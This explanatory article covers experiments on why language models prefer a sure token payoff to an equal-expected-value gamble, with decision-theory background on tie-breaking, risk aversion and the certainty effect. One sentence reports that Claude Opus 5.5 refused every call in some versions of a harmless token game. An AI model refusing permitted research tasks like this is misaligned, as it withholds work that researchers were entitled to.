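# Why AI models prefer the certain option when expected values are equal

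## Equal expected values and how a model's choice is measured

Suppose a language model can choose between 10 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise. Most models that researchers have offered this choice take the certain 10. The tokens are points in a made-up game. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) uses them instead of dollars because nobody can exchange them for anything, so what a model has learned about how people treat money should affect its choice less.

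Economists have used choices of this kind to study people since at least the 1950s. AI researchers have adopted the method because models now make financial decisions for their users. The trading platform Robinhood, for example, lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. In most such decisions one option is better on average, so it is fairly clear what a model should choose if its goal is to maximise the average payoff. In the choice between 10 tokens and the coin flip, both options have the same average payoff, so that goal doesn't favour either one.

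### The two options in numbers

The *expected value* of an option is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. A *sure option* has one guaranteed outcome, and a *gamble* has two or more possible outcomes with stated probabilities. The sure option here has an expected value of 1 × 10 = 10 tokens, and the gamble has the same expected value, 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A choice between options with the same expected value is a *tie*.

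The two options differ in how far their outcomes spread around that average. The usual measure of spread is the *variance*, the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value, weighted by probability. The sure option always gives 10 tokens, so its variance is 0. The gamble gives either 20 or 0 tokens, each 10 away from the average, so its variance is 0.5 × (20 − 10)² + 0.5 × (0 − 10)² = 100. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 10 tokens.

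The average and standard deviation fully describe a 50/50 gamble with two outcomes. If both are 10, the low outcome is 0 (10 − 10) and the high outcome is 20 (10 + 10). So when two options have the same average, they differ numerically only in their spread and what follows from it, such as the chance of ending up with nothing.

Expected value alone can't settle a tie. Suppose a gamble has an expected value of 10. The rule "take the option with the higher expected value" leads to the gamble when the sure amount is 9 and to the sure amount when it is 11, but it gives no answer at 10. A chooser that considers only expected value is *indifferent* at a tie, meaning that it has no preference between the two options. It loses nothing on average by taking either, so neither choice is right or wrong by that standard. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*,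 fitted a statistical version of this chooser to the decisions of nine models, and at every tie it predicts the gamble with a probability of exactly one half. If a model takes the sure option far more than half the time at ties, something other than expected value is influencing its choices.

### Putting the choice to a model

The basic method is a forced choice. Mikaelson and colleagues tell the model in a prompt that it is playing a choice game and must choose one option. One option is an exact number of tokens and the other is the gamble, and the model has to reply with A or B in a fixed format. There is no option for expressing indifference, so even an indifferent model has to pick A or B.

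Most models give somewhat random answers, so a single reply is weak evidence and researchers ask the same question many times. Mikaelson and colleagues put each version to a model 50 times, while Marks and Vollberg simulate 30 participants per model, each making 90 choices in the main condition. Fifty repetitions are enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one. A model that picked at random would usually take the sure option between 18 and 32 times out of 50, so 30 sure choices would be very weak evidence of a preference, while 48 would be strong evidence.

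Each repetition should also start a fresh conversation. Otherwise the model can see its earlier answers and may stick to them, or vary them for the sake of variety. Seeing related choices side by side can matter too, and there is good evidence of this in people. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, offered online workers $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. When workers saw this choice on its own, 23% took the gamble, compared with 45% when it was one line in a list of similar choices. Their explanation is that only one randomly picked line would count for payment, so the "certain" $3 no longer felt certain. That can't be the reason in a model, which gets no payment, but presentation can affect models too. When Mikaelson and colleagues compared showing all the sure amounts together with showing each one separately, Claude Opus 5's switching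 point between the options moved by about 1.5 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, it did not move.

The last precaution is to swap the order of the options. Some models favour the option that comes first or has a particular label, so if the sure option were always Option A, a preference for the letter A would look like a preference for certainty. Marks and Vollberg made the gamble Option A in 45 of every 90 choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, showed every pair twice, once in each order.

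The share of sure choices describes only the replies that pick an option, and some replies don't. Buchanan and Foster found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put roughly a quarter of its probability on replies other than the permitted letters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every call in some versions of the token game, and Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

### What temperature does to repeated answers

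The randomness in a model's replies has a dial, called *temperature*. Before a model writes its next piece of text, it computes a score for every possible continuation, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities. If only the replies "A" and "B" are in play, with scores u(A) and u(B) and temperature T, the formula that Buchanan and Foster set out reduces to this:

probability of A = exp(u(A)/T) / [exp(u(A)/T) + exp(u(B)/T)]

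Suppose the sure option's score is 1 higher than the gamble's. At a temperature of 1, the model takes the sure option 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and to above 99.9% at 0.1, and it falls to 62% at 2, although the difference in scores is 1 in every case. The model chooses each option half the time at every temperature only if the two scores are equal.

Temperature affects how to read the results. Near a temperature of zero, the model gives the higher-scoring reply every time, so 50 repetitions provide no more information than one, and a model with only a slight preference for an option always picks it. At a temperature of 1, the share of sure choices gives some indication of how strong the preference is. Mikaelson and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster both use 1. Marks and Vollberg requested 0.5, but two of their OpenAI models accept only 1, a third model's documentation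 lists its temperature as fixed, and the service through which they accessed the models does not report the setting it applied. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 70% sure choices in one study and 85% in another as a difference in preference without checking the temperatures.

If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, researchers don't need to sample its answers repeatedly. They can read the scores for "A" and "B" directly from a single run, as Buchanan and Foster did for seven models. This works well because those models answer immediately. If a model writes out its reasoning first, randomness enters at every word, and two runs may reach the final letter by different arguments.

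### The price list and the certainty equivalent

When two options have equal expected values, a model's choice shows which one it prefers, but not how much expected value it would give up for that option. A model that takes 10 tokens over a gamble worth 10 on average might also take 7, or it might switch to the gamble as soon as the sure amount drops to 9. Freeman and colleagues call a single choice between two options the "gold standard" for revealing a preference, but point out that it can't show how much the chooser would give up.

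To measure how much a chooser values a gamble, economists use a *price list*, a series of choices in which one thing changes from row to row. *How to reveal people's preferences* (Csermely and Rabas, 2017) compares nine kinds. In the kind relevant here, the gamble stays fixed and the sure amount rises. At some row the chooser switches from the gamble to the sure option. The sure amount in that row is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed payment that the chooser treats as just as good as the gamble.

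Mikaelson and colleagues keep the gamble at a 50% chance of 20 tokens and raise the sure amount from 5 to 15, one token at a time. Of the eleven choices, only the one with a sure 10 tokens is a tie. Three imaginary choosers who all take the higher expected value whenever there is one would differ only on that choice.

| Sure amount | Takes the sure option at a tie | Picks at random at a tie | Takes the gamble at a tie |
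|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 tokens | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| 10 tokens | sure option | each half the time | gamble |
| 11 to 15 tokens | sure option | sure option | sure option |
| Certainty equivalent | about 9.5 | 10 | about 10.5 |

A model's choice can vary between repetitions. For example, it might take a sure 8 in 10% of them, a sure 9 in 40% and a sure 10 in 80%. So the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to these percentages and find the amount where it crosses 50%, which here is a little above 9.

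The certainty equivalent of 9.5 in the first column of the table is the midpoint between two offers. The model gambled when the sure option was 9 tokens and took the sure option when it was 10. It was never offered 9.5, so the estimate doesn't show that it would give up half a token to avoid the gamble. A model that would gamble against a sure 9.99 gets the same 9.5 as a model that would take a sure 9.01. Mikaelson and colleagues report an interval of 9.02 to 9.98 for this pattern, which is nearly the whole gap between the two offers. They count a value of about 9.5 as risk neutrality, which means choosing by expected value alone. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a model described as perfectly risk neutral may still take the sure option at every tie. Finer steps would narrow the gap. Their experiments with dollars use steps of 2.5% of the gamble's expected value, compared with 10%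 in the token game.

Some studies use quicker methods to get a certainty equivalent. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) has models accept or reject a range of sure amounts and takes the midpoint between the accepted and rejected ones, over 15 runs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) asks models for the most they would pay to play a gamble, and they reply with a number and no explanation. A stated price doesn't show how a model chooses when expected values are equal. If a model answers "10" for a gamble with an expected value of 10, it has only reported the expected value, and we still don't know whether it would choose the gamble or a sure 10. Freeman and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, people's stated prices and actual choices could systematically contradict each other.

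### Which model answers, and whether it reasons first

Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text, using a very large body of mostly human writing. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, through examples of good replies, human ratings or rewards for success at tasks. Almost everything researchers know about how models respond to gambles comes from post-trained models, since these are the ones people use.

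Base models continue a document instead of following instructions, so Marks and Vollberg ended the prompt mid-sentence to make the answer the most natural continuation. They had only one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and its provider withdrew it before they could rerun it with their corrected prompts. It could also write only about 20 tokens, while the post-trained models could write up to 20,000. A difference between the base and post-trained models could therefore come from post-training, the prompt, or the room to reason before answering.

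Testing that last possibility requires comparing direct answers with answers that follow *written reasoning*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it replies. Buchanan and Foster prevent written reasoning by ending their prompt with "I choose Option", so the next thing the model writes is its choice. Mikaelson and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI models both ways and found that the early generations came closer to expected value when they explained their thinking first. They couldn't run this comparison on several of the newest models, because users can't switch the reasoning off. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) instead compares models built to reason with models built for conversation. The reasoning models' choices are so regular that a formula with four adjustable numbers reproduces them almost perfectly. The formula fits the choices of GPT-4.1, a conversational model,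 less well.

These comparisons help distinguish between at least three possible sources of the preference for the certain 10. Models may have learned it from human writing, in which case a base model should already prefer the certain option. Post-training may have introduced or strengthened it, in which case the assistant should show a stronger preference than the base model. Or it may arise during reasoning, when a model works out that both options have an expected value of 10 and breaks the tie by avoiding risk. In that case, the same model should choose the certain option more often after written reasoning than when it has to answer immediately.

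## Indifference, tie-breaking and risk aversion

When expected values are equal, a model might take the certain 10 tokens for at least three reasons, and risk aversion is only one of them. An indifferent model has no preference and picks the sure option arbitrarily. A tie-breaking model ranks options by expected value and uses certainty only to choose between equals. A risk-averse model would give up some expected value to avoid the gamble. The difference matters when a model handles money, because real options rarely have equal expected values. When the values differ, a risk-averse model often costs its user money on average, while a tie-breaking model never does.

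Larger amounts make these choosers easier to compare. Suppose the choice is between a sure 50 tokens and a coin flip for 0 or 100. Both options have an expected value of 50, and the gamble's variance is 2,500.

### Picking without a preference

In the puzzle known as Buridan's ass, a donkey stands exactly midway between two identical piles of hay. It has no reason to prefer either pile, so if it can act only on a reason, it starves. The puzzle is named after the 14th-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although Aristotle had already described a man caught between equal hunger and thirst.

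People don't starve in such situations, and the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser explained why in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). Formal theories usually add indifference to preference just so that they can rank every pair of options, according to an abstract in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, the issue of *Social Research* that contained the paper. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser gave indifference more attention. They distinguished between choosing and picking, which the legal scholar Sunstein summarises in *Picking vs. Choosing*. People *choose* when a difference in their preferences determines what they take, and *pick* when their preferences are symmetrical and no reason favours either option.

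In a later essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets. You may take only one and would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular one. She quotes Leibniz's view that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", and calls what people do in these cases picking. She adds that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the symmetry of the preferences and not the size of the stakes.

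The forced choice between A and B has the same structure as choosing from the bowl of sweets. A language model can't get stuck like the donkey, because random sampling produces one of the two letters even if their scores are exactly equal.

Picking need not be random, however. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011) argues that when reasons run out, a person falls back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons", which it distinguishes from tossing a coin. Someone facing a shelf of identical soup cans might always take the one nearest their right hand. An indifferent model might take the sure option half the time, or every time if it habitually answers A and researchers always list the sure option as A. If the model still chooses the certain outcome after researchers change the order, labels and wording, it behaves as if it uses certainty to break ties, and calling this a habit or a preference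 leads to the same predictions.

Repeated choices are better evidence of indifference than a single choice, because one reply of "A" could come from a preference or from an arbitrary pick. Suppose a model takes the sure option in half of 50 fresh conversations, and a slight improvement to either option makes the model take that option every time. This pattern suggests indifference, but some economists deny that behaviour can reveal it. Murray Rothbard, quoted in *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* (2005), wrote that "indifference can never be demonstrated by action", because every action signifies a definite preference. He would have to say that the model had a definite preference in each of the 50 conversations and that the preference kept reversing, which is a much less simple explanation than indifference.

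### Risk aversion and the shape of utility

Economists usually describe risk aversion with a *utility function*, which assigns each amount x a number u(x) for how much the chooser values it. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. A chooser is risk-averse if its utility function is *concave*, meaning each extra token adds less utility than the one before.

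A simple example is u(x) = √x, which gives 50 tokens a utility of about 7.07 and 100 tokens a utility of 10. The first 50 tokens therefore add about 7.07 and the next 50 add only 2.93. Compared with a sure 50 tokens, the coin flip is an equal chance of losing 7.07 or gaining 2.93 in utility, so the sure 50 is better. The expected utility of the gamble is 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5, and its certainty equivalent, the sure amount with the same utility, is 25 tokens.

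The *risk premium* is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, so here it is 50 − 25 = 25 tokens. This chooser would give up to half the expected value to avoid the coin flip. A less curved utility function produces a smaller premium. For example, if u(x) = x^0.9, the certainty equivalent is about 46.3 tokens and the premium about 3.7.

With a concave utility function, the chooser avoids the gamble because it values each additional token less than the last. Some philosophers object that a chooser could value every token equally and still dislike risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes Lara Buchak's alternative, in which a separate function represents how willing someone is to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad. If this function squares the probability of winning, a 50% chance of 100 tokens gets a weight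 of 0.25 and is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 tokens, the same certainty equivalent as with the square root. A certainty equivalent therefore measures how much a chooser would give up to avoid the gamble, but finding out why requires other evidence.

### A small improvement to the gamble

One way to separate the three choosers is to raise the gamble's prize from 100 tokens to 102 and leave everything else unchanged. The gamble's expected value is then 51 tokens, slightly more than the sure 50.

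The tie-breaker switches to the gamble, because it preferred certainty only while the expected values were equal. The chooser with square-root utility stays with the sure option, because the improvement raises the gamble's expected utility only from 5 to about 5.05, while the sure option's utility is about 7.07. It switches when half the square root of the prize exceeds √50, which requires a prize above 200. The gamble is then worth more than 100 tokens on average, over twice the sure amount. The indifferent chooser, which had no steady preference before the improvement, also takes the improved gamble.

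| Prize in the coin flip | Expected value | Indifferent chooser | Tie-breaker | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 49 | sure 50 | sure 50 | sure 50 |
| 100 | 50 | either | sure 50 | sure 50 |
| 102 | 51 | gamble | gamble | sure 50 |
| 198 | 99 | gamble | gamble | sure 50 |
| 202 | 101 | gamble | gamble | gamble |

The indifferent chooser and the tie-breaker differ only when the prize is 100, so distinguishing them requires repeated choices at that prize. Distinguishing the tie-breaker from the risk-averse chooser requires a prize slightly above 100, where the tie-breaker takes the gamble and the risk-averse chooser still takes the sure amount. Raising the sure amount to 51 instead wouldn't help, because all three choosers would take it.

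Philosophers use small improvements to test whether two things are equally good. *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability* (Flanigan and Halstead, 2018) compares how impressive St Paul's Cathedral and the Eiffel Tower are. If they were exactly equal, a minute improvement to St Paul's would make it more impressive than the Eiffel Tower. This reasoning relies on PI-transitivity, the rule that if X is better than Y, and Y is exactly as good as Z, then X is better than Z (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). In the case of the gamble, X is the improved version, Y the original and Z the sure 50.

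In hard comparisons, slightly improving one option often doesn't make it clearly better than the other. Rabinowicz discusses an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems the better artist, and a third artist slightly better than Mozart wouldn't clearly be better than Michelangelo either. Mozart and Michelangelo therefore can't be exactly equal. Chang (2002) concludes in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

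A model could in principle show the same pattern, with no steady preference when the prize is 100 and still none when it is 102. Parity would be a strange explanation, since the two options contain only tokens and stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory notes that the requirement to rank every pair of options is more compelling when the options are similar, such as two investment portfolios.

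Randomness is a more likely explanation. At a temperature of 1, a model whose scores equal the expected values, 51 for the gamble and 50 for the sure option, would take the gamble only 73% of the time. Researchers who run this test on a language model should therefore compare the share of sure choices before and after the gamble's expected value rises from 50 to 51. A fall from 95% to 20% suggests that the model was choosing the sure option to break ties, while a fall from 50% to 27% suggests that it was indifferent and its answers were noisy.

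### The tie-breaking rule and the continuity axiom

The tie-breaker's rule is easy to state exactly. Write μ for an option's expected value, or mean, and σ² for its variance. Option A is better than option B if

μ(A) > μ(B), or μ(A) = μ(B) and σ²(A) < σ²(B).

The rule ranks options by mean and breaks ties in favor of the lower variance. If both are equal, the chooser is indifferent. Mathematicians call such a ranking *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The rule puts a sure 50 above a coin flip for 0 or 100, and it puts a coin flip for 40 or 60 between them. It puts a coin flip for 0 or 102 above the sure 50 because its mean is 51, even though its variance is 2,601.

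The rule ranks every pair of options without cycles, but it isn't equivalent to maximising the expected value of any utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a chooser's preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The tie-breaker violates the *continuity* axiom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, continuity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, there is some probability p such that a lottery with a chance p of A and a chance 1 − p of C is exactly as good as B.

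The tie-breaker ranks a coin flip for 0 or 100 tokens above a sure 49, because its mean is higher, and below a sure 50, because the means are equal and its variance is higher. Suppose a lottery gives 49 tokens with probability p and 50 otherwise, so its mean is 50 − p. If p is 0, the lottery is a sure 50 and ranks above the coin flip. If p is above 0, its mean is below 50 and it ranks below the coin flip, even if the chance of getting 49 is one in a million and the coin flip could give nothing. No value of p makes the two equally good, so the tie-breaker violates the continuity axiom.

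The chooser with square-root utility does not have this problem. It prefers a sure 50 tokens to the coin flip for 100 tokens or nothing, and it prefers the coin flip to a sure 0. It is indifferent between the coin flip and a lottery that gives about a 71% chance of 50 tokens and otherwise nothing, because both have an expected utility of 5 (0.5 × √100 = 5 and 0.707 × √50 ≈ 5).

The tie-breaker prefers a sure 50 to a gamble with an expected value of 50, but prefers the gamble to any smaller sure amount, so it has no exact certainty equivalent. Its choice still switches at 50, which makes its risk premium zero. Many textbooks define risk aversion as preferring a gamble's expected value for certain to the gamble itself, and by that definition the tie-breaker is risk-averse. It is not risk-averse if the definition requires giving up expected value for certainty. The two definitions agree for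 choosers with an ordinary, continuous utility function, because such a chooser that prefers a sure 50 to the gamble also prefers some slightly smaller sure amount to it.

### Utilities in order of priority

Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what happens to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory without the continuity axiom. Nakamura credits him with the theory's first lexicographic extension. In the same book, *Decision Processes*, Robert Thrall weakened the axioms further and applied the result to game theory. Suppes (1955), reviewing the book, describes the procedure that Thrall's applications depend on, which is to maximise the first component of utility, then the second, and so on.

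In *lexicographic expected utility*, each option gets a list of expected utilities in order of priority instead of a single number. One list ranks above another if it has the higher number in the first place where they differ. In *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, Blume et al. calculate the list by applying a hierarchy of utility functions to the same gamble. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives such lists directly from a person's preferences and recovers Hausner's theorem by adding the last of his axioms.

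The tie-breaker fits this theory with a list of two utilities, u₁(x) = x and u₂(x) = −x². The average of the first is the mean payoff, and the average of the second is minus the mean of the squared payoffs. Variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so when two options have the same mean, the one with the lower variance has the higher average of −x². The list is (50, −2,500) for the sure 50 and (50, −5,000) for the coin flip. Because both entries are ordinary averages, the rule still satisfies the independence axiom, which concerns mixing two options with the same third option. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) show in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that a generalisation of this approach works even for choosers that can't rank every pair of options.

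Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a debate about the precautionary principle, the idea that policymakers should err on the side of caution when a catastrophe is possible. Some defenders of the principle formalise it with lexicographic utilities. H. Orri Stefánsson objects that this approach is too sensitive to trivial differences in value, and its defenders have replied.

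A chooser that uses certainty only to break ties takes a sure million tokens over a coin flip for 0 or 2,000,000, but takes the coin flip if the prize rises by a hundredth of a token. It would be odd for someone who valued certainty for its own sake to give it up for so little. The rule makes more sense for a chooser that wants the highest average payoff and needs some way to settle ties, since picking the certain option in a tie doesn't lower that average.

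Defenders of the continuity axiom point out that people often accept tiny risks of terrible outcomes. Many people say that no chance of winning $10 would justify any risk of death, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. They are trading safety for a small gain, which a chooser that put survival strictly first would never do. The argument is weaker against the tie-breaker, which puts the average first and so already accepts large risks for small gains.

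### Why slight risk aversion looks the same

In an experiment, a tie-breaker can be impossible to distinguish from a chooser with very slight risk aversion. Consider the utility function u(x) = x − ex², where e is a small positive number. It is slightly concave, and the expected utility of an option with mean μ and variance σ² is

μ − e(σ² + μ²).

When two options have the same mean, the one with the lower variance scores higher by e times the difference in variance. A sure 50 therefore scores 2,500e more than a coin flip for 0 or 100, and this chooser takes the sure option at every tie, however small e is.

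A slightly risk-averse chooser, whose utility for an amount x is x − ex² with a small positive e, can also pass the small-improvement test by switching to the gamble when its expected value rises slightly above the sure amount. A sure 50 has a utility of 50 − 2,500e, and a coin flip for 0 or 102 has an expected utility of 51 − 5,202e. The coin flip has the higher expected utility if e is below 1/2,702, or about 0.00037.

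The same calculation works for any finite set of choices. The chooser makes every choice that the tie-breaker makes if e is below the smallest non-zero difference in expected value between two paired options, divided by the largest difference in average squared payoff between two paired options. Utility must also keep rising with the number of tokens. This function rises only up to x = 1/(2e), but a small enough e puts that point beyond any payoff in the experiment.

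If e is 0.0001, for example, the certainty equivalent of the original coin flip is about 49.75 tokens. The premium is about a quarter of a token, so this chooser is risk-averse. It switches to the gamble once the prize exceeds about 100.5 tokens. If the prizes are whole numbers, it switches at 101, as the tie-breaker does.

A larger risk premium can go undetected when a test uses coarse steps, as the token game of Mikaelson and colleagues does. A chooser with e = 0.008 makes the same eleven choices in that game as one that prefers certainty only to break ties. But the first chooser's certainty equivalent for the coin flip between 0 and 20 tokens is about 9.06, so it would give up about 0.94 tokens, more than 9% of the gamble's expected value, to avoid the risk.

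Slight risk aversion can look almost like indifference or like a tie-breaking rule, depending on how random the model's choices are. Suppose a model's scores equal the expected utilities of a chooser with e = 0.0001. The sure 50 then scores 0.25 higher than the original gamble, and the improved gamble scores about 0.73 higher than the sure 50. At a temperature of 1, the model takes the sure option 56% of the time at the tie and the improved gamble 67% of the time, which looks almost like indifference. At a temperature of 0.1, the same scores produce 92% and 99.9%. This strong preference at the tie and quick switch to the improved gamble look like a tie-breaking rule.

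Researchers can still narrow the possibilities by using smaller improvements or raising the stakes. Raising the stakes helps because the premium of the chooser with e = 0.0001 is roughly e times the variance, and multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred. Faced with a sure 500 and a coin flip for 0 or 1,000, this chooser has a premium of about 28 tokens. If the prize rises by the same 2% as before, to 1,020, the chooser keeps the sure 500, while a tie-breaker takes the gamble.

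Raising the stakes doesn't reveal every kind of slight risk aversion, though. If u(x) is x to the power 0.99, the risk premium is about 0.7% of the gamble's expected value at any scale, so improving the gamble by 2% always makes the chooser switch to it. Improving it by only 0.5% would reveal the risk aversion, because the chooser would still take the certain option, but a chooser with a power of 0.999 would switch even then.

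An experiment can put an upper limit on a model's risk premium but can't prove that the premium is zero. If a model reliably takes a coin flip for 0 or 102 tokens over a sure 50, its premium for that gamble is below 1 token, or about 2% of the gamble's expected value. If it still takes the gamble when the prize is only 100.2, the limit falls to 0.1 tokens, or about 0.2%.

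## Certainty itself or less variation

A sure 50 tokens is both guaranteed and less variable than a coin flip for 0 or 100. A model that breaks ties by choosing the less variable option would take the sure 50, but so would one that prefers guarantees. Their choices can differ only when both options are risky. Suppose a user asks a model to pick between two risky investments with the same average return. A model that prefers less variation would pick the less volatile investment, while one that cares only about guarantees would pick arbitrarily.

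Most experiments don't show whether AI models prefer certainty itself or less variation. In the choices that Marks and Vollberg used, for instance, one option was always certain, so it also varied less. Prospect theory, a model of human choice that adjusts both payoffs and probabilities, best fitted the choices of eight of their nine AI models, partly because it can reproduce the preference for the certain option when expected values are equal. That result is compatible with either explanation.

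### Mean-preserving spreads

"Less variation" can mean more than one thing. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) defined a *mean-preserving spread*, a change that moves probability from the middle of an option's outcomes outwards on both sides without changing the average. Their version changes the probabilities of four outcomes. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) proposed a simpler version with three, which moves probability from one outcome to a lower one and a higher one. A single step of this kind turns the sure 50 into the coin flip by moving half the probability from 50 to 0 and the other half to 100.

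Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this idea of greater risk is equivalent to two others. The first is that the riskier option adds noise to the other, replacing an outcome with a lottery that has the same average. The second is that no risk-averse chooser, meaning one with a concave utility function, prefers the riskier option.

Variance is a different measure. A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but an option can have a higher variance without being a spread of the other. Take two gambles that are both worth 50 tokens on average:

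- an 80% chance of 60 tokens and otherwise 10, with a variance of 400
- an 80% chance of 39 tokens and otherwise 94, with a variance of 484

A chooser that breaks ties by variance takes the gamble for 60 or 10, which has the lower variance, but one with square-root utility takes the gamble for 39 or 94, because its expected utility is about 6.94 compared with 6.83. The second gamble's higher variance comes mostly from a chance of a large win, which doesn't count against it under square-root utility, and its worst outcome is 39 instead of 10. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that ranking by variance always agrees with ranking by expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic.

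These distinctions disappear when one option is certain. Every gamble with an average of 50 is a mean-preserving spread of a sure 50, and it also has a higher variance and an uncertain outcome. All the rules therefore lead to the sure 50, so we can't tell which rule a model follows if it takes the sure 50 every time.

### A bonus for guarantees

Economists call a liking or dislike of risk for its own sake the *utility of gambling*. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could formulate it within their theory without contradiction. Peter Fishburn published a formal version in 1980, and *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) presents a more general one.

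In one model, the chooser values gambles by expected utility, using a function u, but values sure outcomes with a separate function v. If v(x) is higher than u(x), the difference is a bonus for certainty. Suppose u(x) = x and v(x) = x + 1. A coin flip for 0 or 100 is then worth 50, and a sure 50 is worth 51.

This chooser values a coin flip for 49 or 51 at only 50, the same as the coin flip for 0 or 100, because any risk, however small, removes the whole bonus. A chooser that goes by variance would find the coin flip for 49 or 51 almost as good as the sure 50, because its variance is only 1. Diecidue and colleagues find the abrupt jump psychologically plausible, since people do see a difference in kind between a risky option and a safe one.

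However, the bonus can make a chooser turn down a gamble that can't do worse than the sure amount and might do better. Suppose the choice is between a sure 50 tokens and a coin flip for 50 or 51. The chooser values the gamble at 50.5 but the sure 50 at 51 with the bonus, and so rejects the chance of an extra token. Economists call this a violation of *stochastic dominance*, and Diecidue and colleagues prove that their model avoids it only if the bonus is zero. They think this is why so few economists had written down a theory of the effect, even though it was widely discussed.

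A chooser that uses certainty only to break ties doesn't have this problem. The coin flip for 50 or 51 has the higher average, so the chooser takes it without considering certainty. The proof doesn't apply to this chooser because the model assumes a form of the continuity axiom, which this kind of tie-breaking violates.

A bonus for certainty can also be sensible. Diecidue and colleagues mention that a gamble might require a contract when a sure payment doesn't, and that people can spend a sure payment right away but have to wait for a gamble to pay out. Neither reason applies to points in a made-up game.

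### Halving the chances

We can test whether the guarantee matters by removing it while keeping the expected values equal. If we halve the chance of every prize, the sure 50 tokens becomes a 50% chance of 50, and the coin flip for 100 becomes a 25% chance of 100. Both are now worth 25 tokens on average.

The variances are

0.5 × (50 − 25)² + 0.5 × (0 − 25)² = 625

for the 50% chance of 50, and

0.25 × (100 − 25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 25)² = 1,875

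for the 25% chance of 100. A chooser that breaks ties by variance still prefers the 50% chance of 50. So does every risk-averse chooser, because the 25% chance of 100 is a mean-preserving spread of it. A chooser that breaks ties by certainty has no preference any more, since neither option is certain.

This test applies the *independence axiom*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Under this axiom, a chooser that prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. The intuition is that C is the same in both lotteries, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. Here A is the sure 50, B is the coin flip, C is nothing and p is one half.

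Breaking ties by variance respects the axiom. When expected values are equal, the option with the lower variance also has the lower average squared payoff, which is 2,500 for the sure 50 and 5,000 for the coin flip. Mixing each option with a 50% chance of nothing halves these figures to 1,250 and 2,500, so their order stays the same. It stays the same for any C and any p above zero, because a mixture's average squared payoff is p times the option's own figure plus (1 − p) times C's figure. C's part is the same for both options, so mixing only multiplies the gap between them by p.

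Breaking ties by certainty violates the independence axiom, because the chooser strictly prefers the sure 50 to the coin flip but is indifferent between the two mixtures. Diecidue and colleagues therefore keep the axiom only for comparisons among gambles. At a tie, the violation doesn't reduce the chooser's average payoff, since both mixtures have an expected value of 25.

### The Allais paradox and the certainty effect

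People violate the independence axiom too, in a well-known pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. When offered either $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the sure million. When offered either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the 10% chance of $5 million.

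This combination is the *Allais paradox*. The two choices differ only in the outcome that both options share with 89% probability, which is $1 million in the choice with the sure option and nothing in the other. By the independence axiom, this shared outcome shouldn't affect which option is preferred.

A small bonus for certainty is enough to produce the pattern. In a worked example, Diecidue and colleagues use a logarithmic scale on which the sure million is worth 4.62 and the gamble against it 4.49. The chooser values a million 5% less when it is part of a gamble. At that lower value, the sure million would be worth about 4.38, and the chooser would take the gamble instead. In the choice without a sure option, the $5 million gamble is worth 0.59 and the alternative 0.48.

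The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same thing with smaller amounts in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. They asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure 3,000. When they divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, only 35% chose the 3,000. Curved utility can't explain this, because dividing the chances by four also divides both expected utilities by four. Kahneman and Tversky called it the *certainty effect*, meaning that people give too much weight to certain outcomes compared with merely probable ones.

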